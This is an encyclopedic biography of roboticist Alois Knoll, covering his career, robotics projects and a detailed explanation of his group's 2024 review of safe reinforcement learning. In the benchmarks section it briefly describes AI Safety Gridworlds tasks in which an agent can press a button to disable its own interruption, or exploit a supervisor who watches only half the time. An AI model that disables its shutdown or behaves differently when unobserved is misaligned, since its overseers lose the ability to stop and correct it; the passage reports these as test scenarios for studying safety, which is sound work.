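# Alois Knoll: career, robotics research and work on safe reinforcement learning

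## Education, posts and honours

Alois Christian Knoll (born 1961) is a German computer scientist who works on robotics and artificial intelligence. He has been a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) since 2001 and heads a chair there (in German universities, a permanent research group under one full professor). The group studies how machines perceive, move and work alongside people, and how to build on-board computers that keep running when a component fails. Knoll has published more than 1,000 papers, nearly all with co-authors.

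Knoll comes up in discussions of AI safety mainly because of his work on safe reinforcement learning with his doctoral student Shangding Gu. A robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and a mistake by a heavy robot arm or a car can injure someone, so roboticists need ways to keep a machine within limits while it learns. Knoll has also worked on other topics related to AI safety. The Technical University of Munich's online CV, *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Alois Christian Knoll*, lists a 2021 paper on "crash prediction networks" for self-driving cars, which he and three colleagues contributed to an AI safety workshop. In August 2026 he and two co-authors published a framework for measuring interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a trained model gives the output it does.

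Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Take a warehouse robot that has to carry parcels. At each moment it observes its situation and picks an action, such as turning left or speeding up, using a rule called its *policy* (today usually a neural network). After each action the robot receives a number, the *reward*, which its designers have arranged to be high when the job is going well, for example by giving one point per parcel delivered. The training program repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Nothing in this stops the robot from bumping into people if that gets parcels delivered faster. The designers can subtract points for collisions, but then they have to decide how many parcels a collision is worth, and the robot will accept a collision if it gains enough deliveries. Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps a second number, the *cost*, which counts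 collisions or other harm separately. The policy then has to get as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost under a fixed limit. Even this doesn't make the training itself safe, since the robot may have to collide with things many times before it learns to avoid them.

### From Stuttgart to Munich

Knoll received a diploma in electrical engineering and communications technology from the University of Stuttgart in 1985 and a doctorate in computer science from the Technical University of Berlin in 1988. He stayed in Berlin as a research assistant until 1993, when he completed his Habilitation, the German qualification for teaching a subject as a professor. During those years he worked on using ultrasound to locate and picture solid objects, which is one way for a robot to sense what is in front of it. The dates come from his Technical University of Munich profile, *Prof. Dr.-Ing.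 Alois Knoll*.

In the same year he moved to Bielefeld University as a full professor and head of its computer engineering group, and he stayed until 2001. Some summaries of his life wrongly list Bielefeld under "education", but he was on the staff there and his degrees are from Stuttgart and Berlin. *Alois Knoll*, a short biography from the Austrian research centre Pro2Future, wrongly gives 1991 as the year he left Bielefeld for Munich, two years before he arrived in Bielefeld.

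Knoll sat on the board of directors of the Fraunhofer Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AIS) from May 2001 to April 2004, according to the World Robot Conference's biography, *Alois C. Knoll*. His time on the board overlapped with his move to Munich. Fraunhofer is Germany's big organisation for applied research, and AIS has since become part of its institute for intelligent analysis and information systems. Knoll ran one of the AIS robotics departments, which worked on educational robots. In 2002 the group started Roberta, a programme of robot courses meant to interest more girls in the field.

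He took up his professorship at TUM in autumn 2001. He was executive director of the university's computer science institute from April 2004 to March 2006, and served on the board of the university's central institute for medical technology.

Knoll holds the chair of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and Real-Time Systems at the Technical University of Munich. The German name is *Lehrstuhl für Robotik, Künstliche Intelligenz und Echtzeitsysteme*, and the university uses the matching English name on its page for *MITNAND*, a traffic project that Knoll co-leads. Real-time systems are computers that have to respond within a guaranteed time, like the one that fires an airbag. The chair's name is sometimes wrongly given as ending in "Embedded Systems", an understandable mistake because embedded systems (computers built into other machines) are one of its research areas. Artificial intelligence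 may be a later addition to the name, since Pro2Future lists his professorship as "Real-Time Systems and Robotics".

Knoll turned 65 in March 2026, but no retirement notice or successor's name has been found. In August 2026 the contact page of his chair at the Technical University of Munich still had his name directly under the name of the chair, and the university's research portal has new papers of his from February, June and August of that year. The chair archived its website in June 2026, but probably not to prepare for his retirement, since an earlier version of the site already linked to one archive covering 2001 to 2018 and another from July 2022. The chair's home page also offers visitors a conversation with a digital avatar called "Prof. K", where the K stands for both Knoll and KI, the German abbreviation for AI.

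### Advising the EU and bringing robots to market

Knoll has spent a good part of his career organising research. From 2007 to 2009 he belonged to the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), then the European Union's highest advisory body on information technology. He also sat on its subgroup for "future and emerging technologies", the EU's label for long-range, high-risk research. There he helped develop the idea of the flagships, a small number of very large research projects, and co-wrote the report that set it out, *European Challenges and Flagships 2020 and Beyond*.

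One of the flagships that followed was the Human Brain Project, in which Knoll led the work on neurorobotics (linking brain models to robot bodies) from 2013 to 2023. He had helped to design a funding scheme that later paid for his own research. However, his term as an adviser ended four years before the project began, and he is on record as shaping the scheme's general concept, not as choosing which project won.

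The EU also funded ECHORD, the European Clearing House for Open Robotics Development, and its successor ECHORD++. Knoll started ECHORD and coordinated ECHORD++. A robot that works well in a university laboratory may never become a product, so the two projects brought universities, research institutes and robot makers together to get new technology ready for sale. They ran from 2009 to 2018 according to Knoll's university profile, though the chair's older website lists 2008 as ECHORD's first year.

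It is hard to judge how well this worked. In its news from those years, the chair at the Technical University of Munich announced a video about ECHORD++'s "Robotics Innovation Facilities" and reported thousands of visitors at the Automatica trade fair in 2016, as well as a remark by the EU commissioner Günther Oettinger that the scheme made it easier for small and medium-sized firms to get EU money. This is decent evidence that companies and politicians paid attention, but it doesn't show how many robots reached the market.

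### fortiss and TUMCREATE

In 2009 Knoll co-founded fortiss, a software research institute in Munich. The state of Bavaria, TUM and Fraunhofer set it up jointly, and it is now Bavaria's state institute for information technology. It does research with companies so that industry and TUM's computer scientists can learn from each other. Knoll was the director responsible for cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software senses and controls something physical, such as a car or a production line.

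He held that post until 2018. His online CV still lists him as fortiss director, but the text is older than the 2022 website on which it appears. It mentions "over 600 technical papers" directly above a list of 1,073 publications, and describes him as currently coordinating ECHORD++, which ended in 2018.

TUMCREATE is a research venture in Singapore, run by the Asian branch of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) with Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and funded by Singapore's National Research Foundation. It originally studied electric transport in megacities. Another TUM researcher's CV lists two programmes, "Electromobility in Megacities" and, later, "Towards the Ultimate Transport System". According to TUM's magazine, *Faszination Forschung*, Singapore plans to rely entirely on electric vehicles, and one of TUMCREATE's projects was a computer simulation of the city's power grid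 to see how it would behave with very large numbers of them charging.

Knoll worked with TUMCREATE from 2011 to 2021, and for the last five of those years he was also a visiting professor at NTU. Accounts of his title at TUMCREATE differ. In his CV, the Technical University of Munich calls him a "Scientific Advisor" who focused on methods and working systems for modelling, simulation and optimisation. Elsewhere he is described as "Program Principal Investigator", in charge of a research programme, and head of a group for "area-interlinking design analysis". He may have held both roles, either at different times or at once. "Scientific Advisor" is the safer choice because his own university used it, although an adviser and a programme head can have very different levels of responsibility for the results.

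Knoll is said to have been Chief Digital Officer of the traffic systems business of Siemens Mobility from 2019 to 2020, but this is the least certain item in his career. Neither the profile nor the CV on TUM's website mentions it. The CV is too old for the omission to mean much, but the profile runs to 2023 and covers his other outside posts. The business now trades as Yunex and makes traffic control technology. For example, its software was due to control twelve traffic lights in the town of Ellwangen in a trial that heise online covered in *Digital twin controls traffic lights in Ellwangen*. The job would fit Knoll's research on traffic, which makes it plausible but doesn't confirm it.

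### Students, conferences and journals

Knoll has supervised more than 100 doctoral theses, according to the Technical University of Munich. That is an average of about three a year since he first became a professor. It helps to explain his publication count, since a chair of this size produces papers far faster than one person could write them. His name on a paper does not show how much of the work was his.

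Several people who took their doctorates with Knoll or worked in his group afterwards have become professors. They include Jianwei Zhang in Hamburg, Florian Röhrbein in Chemnitz, Manuel Giuliani, who went to Bristol, and Guang Chen, his frequent co-author on computer vision and self-driving cars.

In 2008 he and his colleague Klaus Kuhn founded a graduate school for information science in health, with support from German industry. It put medical and computer science students on shared research projects, and more than 40 doctoral students had passed through it by the time he wrote his CV. In 2010 he set up a master's programme at TUM called Robotics, Cognition, Intelligence, which began with fewer than ten students and grew into the second-largest programme in the computer science faculty.

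His lectures have covered real-time systems, digital signal processing, cognitive systems and autonomous driving. Much of the chair's other teaching is practical. In the 2017 programme at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), students designed a snake-like robot, an autonomous bicycle and a humanoid called Roboy. A student team from the chair came second in the logistics league of the 2014 RoboCup, the robot world championship, and TUM students won the first Audi Autonomous Driving Cup in 2015.

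Knoll initiated the first conference on humanoid robots under the IEEE, the international engineering society, and was its programme chair in 2000. He was general chair of the 2003 edition and chaired Germany's largest robotics conference in 2004 and 2008. In 2015 he was programme chair of IROS, one of the main international robotics conferences. He has also been editor-in-chief of the journal *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*.

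### Honours

His first award was the Carl Ramsauer Prize in 1990, for the best doctoral thesis in computer science. The School of Engineering at the University of Tokyo made him a fellow in 2010.

The IEEE made Knoll a Fellow, its highest grade of membership, effective 1 January 2023. Each year it promotes fewer than 0.1% of its voting members to this grade. His citation, published in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Congratulations to the IEEE Fellows Class of 2023*, is "for contributions to Human-Robot Interaction and Neurorobotics" and does not include safe reinforcement learning.

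In November 2025, acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering, announced Knoll as one of 27 new members (acatech, 2025). Existing members elect new ones, and the academy now has more than 700 members. They work unpaid on its main task, advising politicians and the public on technology under a mandate from the federal government and Bavaria.

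## Robots, vehicles and brain-inspired machines

Knoll's IEEE citation begins with human-robot interaction, which he was already studying at Bielefeld in the 1990s. In Munich he moved on to robotic surgery, cars and machines modelled on animals. One of his more recent projects is on robots that learn new tasks without losing the ability to do old ones.

### The Bielefeld assembly robot

Knoll, Hildebrandt and Zhang built a robot that could ask questions about its instructions, and described it in *Instructing Cooperating Assembly Robots through Situated Dialogues in Natural Language* (1997). It took one instruction at a time, so the person could see the result before giving the next. Giving a robot the whole order at the start as a script is simpler, but the robot then can't ask what to do when something unforeseen happens, such as a part rolling off or the order turning out to be ambiguous.

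Two robot arms hung over a table with parts from a wooden construction kit for children aged four and up. Each arm had a gripper, a force sensor and a small camera, and another camera viewed the whole table from above. The goal was to build a toy aircraft, which some adults had trouble doing even with the drawing in front of them.

At the start of each step, the robot used the overhead camera to identify the type, colour and position of every part. It then asked for an instruction. One program analysed the sentence, and a planner filled in what the person had left out. If the order was to pick up a bolt, for instance, the planner chose the combination of bolt and arm that needed the least movement. It then split the job into small actions, the arms carried them out, and the cycle began again.

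In the published sample dialogue, an instructor has the robot build the aircraft's elevator control from a slat, a bolt and a cube. He first asks for the screw to go "on" the slat. The robot replies that the parts are in the wrong places for that, so he asks for it to go through the middle hole, which works. He uses both "bolt" and "screw" for the same part, and the robot has to understand both. Screwing the bolt into the cube was the hardest movement. The arms had to find the start of the thread, take a new grip after every turn and then tighten the bolt, and the wooden threads tended to jam. By adjusting their force as they worked, the arms could screw in the bolt even when it was up to 15 degrees out of line.

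In 1997 the instructor typed everything. Zhang and Knoll (2003), in *A Two-Arm Situated Artificial Communicator for Human–Robot Cooperative Assembly*, added a microphone, a standard speech recogniser and cameras that followed the person's gestures. If there were several slats of the right kind, the robot now said so, and the person could point at one. When a camera lost sight of a part or a force rose too high, the robot tried to repair the step itself and asked for help if it couldn't. Sometimes one arm couldn't grasp a part until the other had turned it, and the two arms learned suitable sequences of moves through reinforcement learning.

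In *Control Architecture and Experiment of A Situated Robot System for Interactive Assembly* (2002), Zhang and Knoll compared the robot's cognitive abilities to those of a child of three or four. That seems generous, because the speech recogniser accepted only sentences that fitted a grammar the researchers had written, and they had also coded the robot's knowledge by hand. The 1997 and 2003 papers give no success rates, so it is hard to tell how often the robot completed a whole dialogue. Knoll's chair in Munich later took part in JAHIR, a project on people and industrial robots working together.

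### Teaching a surgical robot to tie knots

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and feels little of what the instruments touch. A knot that takes a second to tie by hand can take up to three minutes. Knoll's group worked on these problems with heart surgeons in Munich. *Towards robotic heart surgery*, by Bauernschmitt, Schirmbeck and colleagues, describes how they introduced autonomous procedures into an experimental remote-controlled robot.

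The robot, EndoPAR, had four arms hanging from a frame, three with instruments and one with a stereo camera. The surgeon steered it with two pen-like handles, and small motors in the handles let the surgeon feel the forces at the instrument tips. An early version tied knots by replaying movements that a programmer had specified point by point, which works only if everything is exactly where the programmer expected.

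Mayer, Gomez and colleagues (2008), in *A System for Robotic Heart Surgery that Learns to Tie Knots*, had a robot learn the most delicate step of tying a knot from people. In this step, one gripper winds the thread around another. The winding gripper can return to an earlier position but need to move differently from there, so its controller needs some memory of how it got there. The team, which included Knoll and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network with cells that can hold a value over many steps.

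People steered the robot through 25 loops, each recorded as about 1,300 positions a tenth of a millimetre apart. The network had to predict the next small movement from the gripper's position. After a short run-in, it received its own predictions as input, so its errors built up and it had to learn to finish the loop without the recording.

The usual training method, which adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the error, failed completely. Another method, Evolino, succeeded in all 20 attempts. It splits the network into two parts:

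y(t) = Wφ(t)

Here y(t) is the movement at time t, φ(t) is the state of the memory cells, which depends on everything the network has received so far, and W is a table of weights. Evolino makes many random variants of the memory cells, combines them into networks, and keeps and mutates the variants that do best. Linear regression finds the best weights directly, so W doesn't need to be evolved.

The robot wound the loop in an average of 3.4 seconds on a model heart inside an artificial rib cage. This cut the time for the whole knot from 33.7 seconds with the preprogrammed controller to 25.8 seconds. The robot still made clean loops when the team rotated the starting movement by up to 20 degrees. The rest of the knot still ran on fixed programs, and a person had to push the needle through the tissue. Mayer and colleagues wrote that their networks outperformed the surgeons they had learned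 from, but they published times only for the networks and the preprogrammed controller, not for a surgeon using the same robot.

In *Selective automation and skill transfer in medical robotics* (2012), Knoll, Mayer and colleagues worked on more of the knot-tying task and wanted the robot to learn from very few examples, ideally one. They used *scaffolding*, an idea from psychology in which a teacher gives the learner an outline before showing the details. Here the outline is a list of movements for each arm, such as "move in a straight line until the gripper closes" or "pull until the thread is tight". It doesn't include positions or forces, which the robot gets from the demonstration.

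A surgeon then ties the knot by steering the robot, and the software has to find where one movement ends and the next begins. It looks for moments when the gripper opens or closes and when the hand slows down. People slow down where they have to be precise, and psychologists have a formula for this:

ds/dT = W(s)/b

The left side is the speed of the hand, W(s) is the width of the path it must follow at point s, and b is a constant. If the width halves, the hand moves half as fast. The software preserves these slow, precise points and smooths the rest to remove the surgeon's tremor. If it smoothed everything, the point where the gripper picks up the thread might shift by a millimetre, and the robot would miss the thread.

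The program repeats a curved movement in a new place by simulating a fluid. It stirs the fluid along the recorded curve and drops in a particle, and the gripper follows the particle. If the particle starts slightly off course, the current draws it back towards the curve. In early trials the particles often went too fast and ended up in a whirlpool, so the team had to adjust the flow.

The team recorded 30 knots. The software rejected some early attempts because the users tied the knot in their own way, but it accepted nearly all of them once the users knew the outline. The researchers then picked 15 demonstrations at random and applied them to a cadaver heart they had moved a few centimetres to one side. This worked only for small shifts. The arms were accurate to about 2 mm, and the instrument shafts could bend by 15 mm under a small force, so the software had only approximate positions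 for the tips. Knoll and colleagues published no knot times or success rates for these runs, which makes it hard to compare the method with the one from 2008.

### RACE: cars with central computers

Car makers traditionally add a new electronic function by adding another small computer. According to *The RACE Project* (2019), by Knoll, Buckl and colleagues, a Volkswagen Passat had about ten of these computers in 1996 and about forty in 2005. Some manufacturers estimate that more than 20 functions in a single car each determine its speed independently. RACE, a German project by Siemens, fortiss, TUM and other partners, aimed to run these functions as software on a few central computers. A car maker could then add a function much as one installs an app on a phone.

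Putting everything on a few computers makes each of them more important. The RACE prototype also had no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, so the driver could not steer if the electronics failed. The system therefore had to be *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a fault, whereas many driver-assistance systems switch off when they detect one.

Redundancy makes this possible. In the strictest arrangement, each central computer has two processors that both calculate the steering command, and software compares the results. If they differ, that computer stops steering, because the comparison alone doesn't show which result, if either, is correct. A second computer with its own pair of processors and the same steering program then takes over. It can run the program all the time or start it only when the first computer fails, which saves computing power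 but makes the takeover slower.

*An Automated Electric Vehicle Prototype Showing New Trends in Automotive Architectures* (2015), by Buechel, Frtunikj and colleagues, described a car with five central computers. Because a spare computer needs power and a working cable, three ran on one power supply and two on another, and the car had two network rings side by side so that a break in one left the other intact. The steering could draw on both power supplies. The team didn't duplicate the brake electronics because the brakes still had a mechanical fallback.

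None of this helps if the steering program itself has a mistake, because both processors will produce the same error. RACE could therefore also run two differently written programs, or pair the main program with a simpler one that checks whether its results are plausible. The operating system keeps programs apart, so a crash in the entertainment system shouldn't affect the steering.

The team built the system into electric sports cars and tested them on a rig, with external motors connected to all four wheels to imitate driving. Several safety-critical functions worked, but during the project the cars never got all the functions they needed to drive on a test site. The 2019 account by Knoll and colleagues doesn't give the number of faults they tried or the time the backup took to step in, the figures most needed to judge such a design. The team also left most of the protection against malicious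 software for later. Their tools could check that each program received the data it needed, but could not guarantee that all the programs together would respond correctly and in time.

One planned use was for the car to park itself on a wireless charging station, where it has to stop within about 10 cm to either side. Buechel and colleagues first tried to find the station with a single camera and printed markers. Changing light outdoors led to false detections and wrong distances, so they decided the car needed a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car also had a remote emergency button that cut power to the motors and applied the parking brake. They considered this safe enough because the car would only drive itself while parking, at low speed.

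After RACE ended, Siemens fitted out a parcel delivery van for road tests. Knoll and colleagues recommended starting with small manufacturers of special vehicles, since a big car maker would have to reorganise itself to change its whole electronic system. Knoll continued to work on the subject and published a paper in 2021 with Hadi Askaripoor and Morteza Hashemi Farzaneh on designing redundant car electronics.

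His group also works on roadside sensors, which can detect a cyclist when a parked van hides them from an approaching car. Researchers need large collections of recorded traffic to train and test programs that recognise road users. The group published a dataset in the A9 series in 2022, followed in 2023 by the TUMTraf Intersection Dataset, which contains camera and lidar recordings from a city junction. The paper on the intersection dataset won a best student paper award. In 2024 the group released another TUMTraf dataset for cooperative perception, in which cars and roadside sensors combine what they detect. Walter Zimmer is the first author of both TUMTraf papers listed on the home page of the chair at the Technical University of Munich.

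### Neurorobotics and the mouse robot

Knoll's part of the Human Brain Project was neurorobotics, which tries to give a simulated brain something to see and something to move. Without these, researchers can check whether the brain's cells fire in a realistic pattern, but not whether it could steer an animal around an obstacle.

The project's Neurorobotics Platform connects brain models to simulated bodies. The body's sensors send signals to the brain model, and the model's output drives the muscles or motors. A physics program then calculates how the body moves, and the sensors send the new readings back to the brain model. With a simulated body, researchers can repeat an experiment exactly and don't have to repair a robot each time it falls.

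Many of the brain models are spiking neural networks, whose cells exchange short pulses as nerve cells do. Large networks need a supercomputer, and in 2022 Benedikt Feldotto, Knoll and many co-authors published a paper on running them on such machines together with a simulated body. The Technical University of Munich's publication list includes two more papers from that year, one on a tool for designing robot bodies on the platform and one on how muscles work together. The muscle study used both simulation and recordings of the muscles' electrical activity.

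If a brain model makes a simulated mouse walk properly, such a brain could control such a body, but a real mouse may do it differently, since very different controllers can produce the same walk. Spiking networks can be useful to engineers whether or not they match a real brain. In 2021, Javier Lopez-Randulfe, Knoll and two colleagues used one to detect objects with car radar.

Zhenshan Bing, Alex Rohregger, Knoll and five others built a robot modelled on a mouse, with a flexible spine, and found that bending the spine sideways improved the robot's movement. They published the work in *Science Robotics* in 2023. Many four-legged robots have a stiff trunk and move only their legs, while a running animal also bends its back. Bending sideways can lengthen a step and tighten a turn, which is useful for a small robot with little room for strong motors. Several of the researchers had already worked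 on a rat robot with a soft, motor-driven spine and published a paper in 2022 on how it walked.

Knoll also co-authored a 2024 paper on a rat-like robot that influences the emotional states of live rats. Guanglu Jia and colleagues had the robot interact with the rats using patterns it had learned, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* put the work on its cover that December.

### Lifelong reinforcement learning

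A neural network usually stores everything it learns in the same set of weights. If a robot arm learns to open a drawer and then to press a button, the second round of training can change the weights it needs for the drawer. AI researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. One way to avoid it is to train on all the tasks together, but a robot in a home or factory will meet new tasks one after another, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

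Yuan Meng, Zhenshan Bing, Knoll and five colleagues worked on this problem in *Preserving and combining knowledge in robotic lifelong reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The home page of the chair at the Technical University of Munich lists it among its featured papers. Preserving knowledge means the robot can still open a drawer after learning ten other things. Combining it means a robot that can open a drawer and pick up a cup should be able to put the cup in the drawer without starting from scratch.

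Preserving old skills can conflict with using them to learn new ones. The safest way to preserve a skill is to give it its own network and never change it, but then nothing the robot learned about drawers helps it with cupboards. If all skills share one network, they can build on each other, but learning a new task may damage the old skills. A lifelong learner needs a compromise between these two arrangements.

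## The 2024 review of safe reinforcement learning and Knoll's public statements

A robot that keeps learning in a home or factory will make mistakes there. By 2022, researchers had proposed dozens of ways to keep such a robot within safe limits. That year, Knoll, Shangding Gu and several colleagues posted a survey of the previous 20 years of work. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* published the final version in December 2024.

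Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) ask five questions in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*: how to find a safe policy, how much data that takes, what applications exist, what benchmarks can test the methods and what challenges remain. They call these "2H3W", for two hows and three whats. Gu is the first of the seven authors and Knoll the last, the usual place for the head of a research group. The Human Brain Project partly funded the work.

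### Putting a price on collisions

Most of the methods in the review start from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a mathematical description of a task with safety limits. It lists the situations a robot can be in (its states), the actions it can take, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. The problem is then to

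maximise J(π) subject to C_i(π) ≤ b_i for every i

Here π is the policy, J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, C_i(π) is the average total of one kind of cost, and b_i is the limit on that cost. A delivery robot might have one limit for collisions and another for wear on its motors. The totals usually give less weight to later steps:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over many runs, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Costs use the same formula. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start, so the limit is not simply a maximum number of collisions.

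Leave that weighting aside and suppose a robot has three policies to choose from and may cause at most one collision per run on average. Policy A earns the most reward but breaks the limit. B is the right choice, because it earns more than C and both are within the limit. A program can find B by charging a price, λ, for each collision above the limit and giving a credit for each one below it:

score = reward − λ(cost − 1)

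| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

At λ = 1 the penalty for collisions is too small, and the unsafe policy A scores highest. At λ = 2 B scores highest. At λ = 4 the penalty is too large, and the program selects C, giving up three points of reward for safety that the limit doesn't require.

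Nobody knows the right λ beforehand, so *primal-dual* methods adjust it during training, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In this example, A and B have equal scores when λ is about 1.82. Just below that value, the program picks A, measures a cost of 2 and raises λ. Just above it, the program picks B, measures a cost of 0.9 and lowers λ by a tenth as much. It therefore keeps switching and uses A about once in every eleven rounds. The average cost is then exactly 1 and the average reward is 8.18, slightly better than B alone.

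In theory this mixture is the best solution, but in one round out of eleven the robot runs a policy with twice the permitted cost. Gu and colleagues report the same problem with real primal-dual algorithms, which can be unstable and take unsafe actions during training. They also note that it is hard to choose how fast the program should learn with one of these algorithms.

### Limits on averages and limits on each step

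Policy B has a weakness even if the program settles on it permanently. Its average of 0.9 collisions per run could come from nine runs with no collisions and a tenth with nine. The policy would meet its limit, but the tenth run could endanger anyone near the robot.

One reply is to change the kind of limit. The CMDP above has a cumulative constraint, which covers the total over a whole run. A per-step constraint applies at every moment:

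c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d for every step t

This means the cost c of taking action a_t in state s_t must never exceed d. If a collision costs 1 and d is 0, B fails and only C passes. Gu and colleagues make this distinction when they describe CMIX, a method for teams of learning machines that has both an average limit and a peak limit. CMIX stayed within its limits in experiments, but they point out that it has no proof of safety.

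Some measures are compromises between the two. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad run. If the limit is 5%, B fails because 10% of its runs go badly. *Conditional value at risk* is the average over only the worst runs, which is nine collisions for the worst tenth of B's runs. The review covers algorithms that use each of these measures.

Per-step limits are harder to enforce than cumulative ones. A program can check a cumulative limit by counting collisions afterwards, but to prevent the next collision it has to predict which actions would cause one before the robot moves. A strict limit can also make a robot useless, since the safest action is often to stay where it is. A cumulative limit suits some kinds of harm better, such as gearbox wear, which builds up over thousands of individually harmless steps.

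### Other ways to find a safe policy

The review divides methods into model-based ones, which use a model of how the world responds to the robot's actions, and model-free ones, which learn from trial and error without one. Within both groups, researchers have tried several ways to keep a policy safe.

*Trust-region* methods change the policy only a little at a time, so data collected with the old policy still gives a fair idea of whether the new one will stay within the safety limit. The program can then reject a change that would break it. The best-known example, constrained policy optimisation, dates from 2017. Each update takes a lot of computation, and errors in the method's approximations can push the policy over the limit.

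*Lyapunov functions*, which are more than a century old, come from control engineering. Such a function gives each state a number, a bit like the energy of a swinging pendulum, and the program allows only actions that keep the number from rising. If the function is well chosen, the robot can't leave the safe region. But engineers usually have to design it by hand, which requires knowing how the robot and its surroundings behave.

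Another approach has the robot explore outwards from states known to be safe. A statistical technique called a *Gaussian process* estimates how dangerous a nearby state is and how uncertain that estimate is. The robot enters the state only if it looks safe even under a pessimistic estimate, and the measurements it takes there improve the next estimate. This makes safety highly probable but not certain. *Formal methods* are meant to provide certainty by proving that an action is safe, but they need an accurate model, and the calculations can become unmanageable for a robot with many joints.

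A program can also correct a policy's output without changing the policy. In one project covered by the review, an extra layer of the neural network replaced unsafe actions with safe ones, and the researchers tried it on a six-joint industrial arm. Gu and colleagues doubt that it would work as well on more complex tasks. They conclude that nobody has yet found a way to rigorously guarantee safety during exploration while the reward keeps improving.

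Safe learning is harder when several robots learn together, because an action that is safe for one may endanger another. The review describes safe learning for groups as a young field and lists the case of a million agents as an unsolved problem.

### How much data a safe policy takes

Theorists measure the need for data by *sample complexity*, the number of steps of experience after which an algorithm is sure to have a policy close to the best one. The review gives a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat in general:

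|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

|S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and ε is how far the policy's reward may fall short of the best possible. The formula leaves out constant factors. Halving ε quadruples the data. Moving γ closer to 1 also raises the amount, because the program then has to take account of consequences further in the future.

For a small task with 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 million steps, which would take a robot acting ten times a second almost four months. One model-based algorithm in the review comes close to this bound. For the model-free algorithms, the same numbers give between a billion steps, or about three years, and 10³⁶, which no robot could carry out. These are worst-case guarantees, and an algorithm may need far less data in practice. The largest figures may be due more to the difficulty of the proofs than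 to the algorithms themselves.

Gu and colleagues recalculated the published result for one algorithm, CSPDA. Its developers had claimed a figure that comes to a billion steps in this example. Gu and colleagues noticed that part of the algorithm needs extra data from a simulator. When they included that data, they got a formula that gives 10¹⁷ steps, 100 million times as many.

The formulas are of limited use for building a robot. The review defines closeness to the best policy by reward alone, so an engineer can't use the number of steps to predict how many collisions will happen during learning. The formulas also require a finite number of states, while a robot arm can be in infinitely many positions. Nine of the model-free methods in the review, including several designed for neural networks, have no proven rate of learning.

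### From test environments to real robots

Researchers mostly compare these methods in simulation. In AI Safety Gridworlds, the simplest benchmark in the review, a program moves around a grid. In one task it must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped before it reaches its goal, but it can detour to a button that disables the interruption. In another, a supervisor punishes the program for taking a forbidden shortcut but is present only half the time. In Safety Gym, simulated robots must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Safe Control Gym adds disturbances like those a real machine would meet, so it is better preparation for work on hardware.

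Most applications were also still in simulation. One team trained a program to change lanes in a traffic simulator and checked it against recordings of real traffic. Exceptions included a small humanoid robot that learned to walk and one of the first real cars to learn by reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues found that the methods for driving still could not guarantee safety in complex surroundings with several moving obstacles.

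Knoll and his co-authors concluded in the 2024 review that "there is a long way to go toward real-world applications", partly because a policy that is safe in simulation may fail when a sensor breaks or an attacker feeds it false data. They also knew of no industrial standard for deploying reinforcement learning, and they left open whether the programmer or the user should bear more of the responsibility when a robot hurts someone. People can also give a system the wrong goals, by accident or on purpose. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters trained to make racist remarks.

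Some of this has changed since. In October 2026 TUM (2026) opened a centre called RoboGym, where about 100 humanoid and service robots are to learn specific skills in 48 training cells. A month later, TUM's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) announced a model that continuously learns new skills without forgetting old ones and teaches robots to recognize their limits. The second ability matters for safety because a robot that can tell when a task is beyond it can stop or ask for help.

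Universities are now building facilities for learning on large numbers of physical robots, so the review's verdict looks dated for prepared rooms. It is still plausible for streets and kitchens, where nobody controls what will be in the robot's way. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods in Robotics* (2025), from Hunan University in China, also praises the results of reinforcement learning in robot control before discussing the problem of deploying it in the real world.

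### What Knoll has said in interviews

Seven people wrote the review, so it is a poor guide to Knoll's own views. No public statement by him on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation has turned up in interviews, talks or open letters.

Knoll spoke about AI at greatest length in *Billion dollar brain*, a March 2016 interview in Robotics and Automation News. Montaqim (2016) published a shorter version on Robohub, titled *Billion dollar brain with Professor Alois Knoll*. It leaves out conditions that Knoll attached to two of his answers, so the original is the better source.

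The interviewer asked whether deep learning, which had recently beaten an expert at the board game Go, would also let robots find their way around unfamiliar places. Knoll replied that a "disembodied" intelligence takes in data and puts out data, while a robot has to respond to a changing environment in real time, which is much harder. A computer can spend a minute on a move in Go. He added that people would probably not spend much money on a machine that could only help them play Go.

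Knoll was wary of using the word "intelligence" for machines because people take it to mean human intelligence. He thought human intelligence develops over years in a human body and would not work in a different body, so he rejected the idea of copying a mind into a computer and putting the computer into a robot. He still called himself "a very strong supporter of developing AI", partly because trying to develop it teaches people about themselves.

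He also predicted that household appliances and factory machines would gradually get more sensors and computing power, with no sudden breakthrough to a universal robot. Ten years later, his university is training humanoid robots, but for specific jobs.

Knoll thought it very likely that robots would reach the level of a cat or dog, and that people would then demand rights for them. "Would you then be allowed, for example, to remove their batteries?" he asked. When the interviewer pressed him, he said he didn't think robots should have rights, at least as long as people could make sure they didn't develop a personality of their own. The Robohub version of the interview gives his answer only as "I don't think so". He stressed that all of this was speculation.

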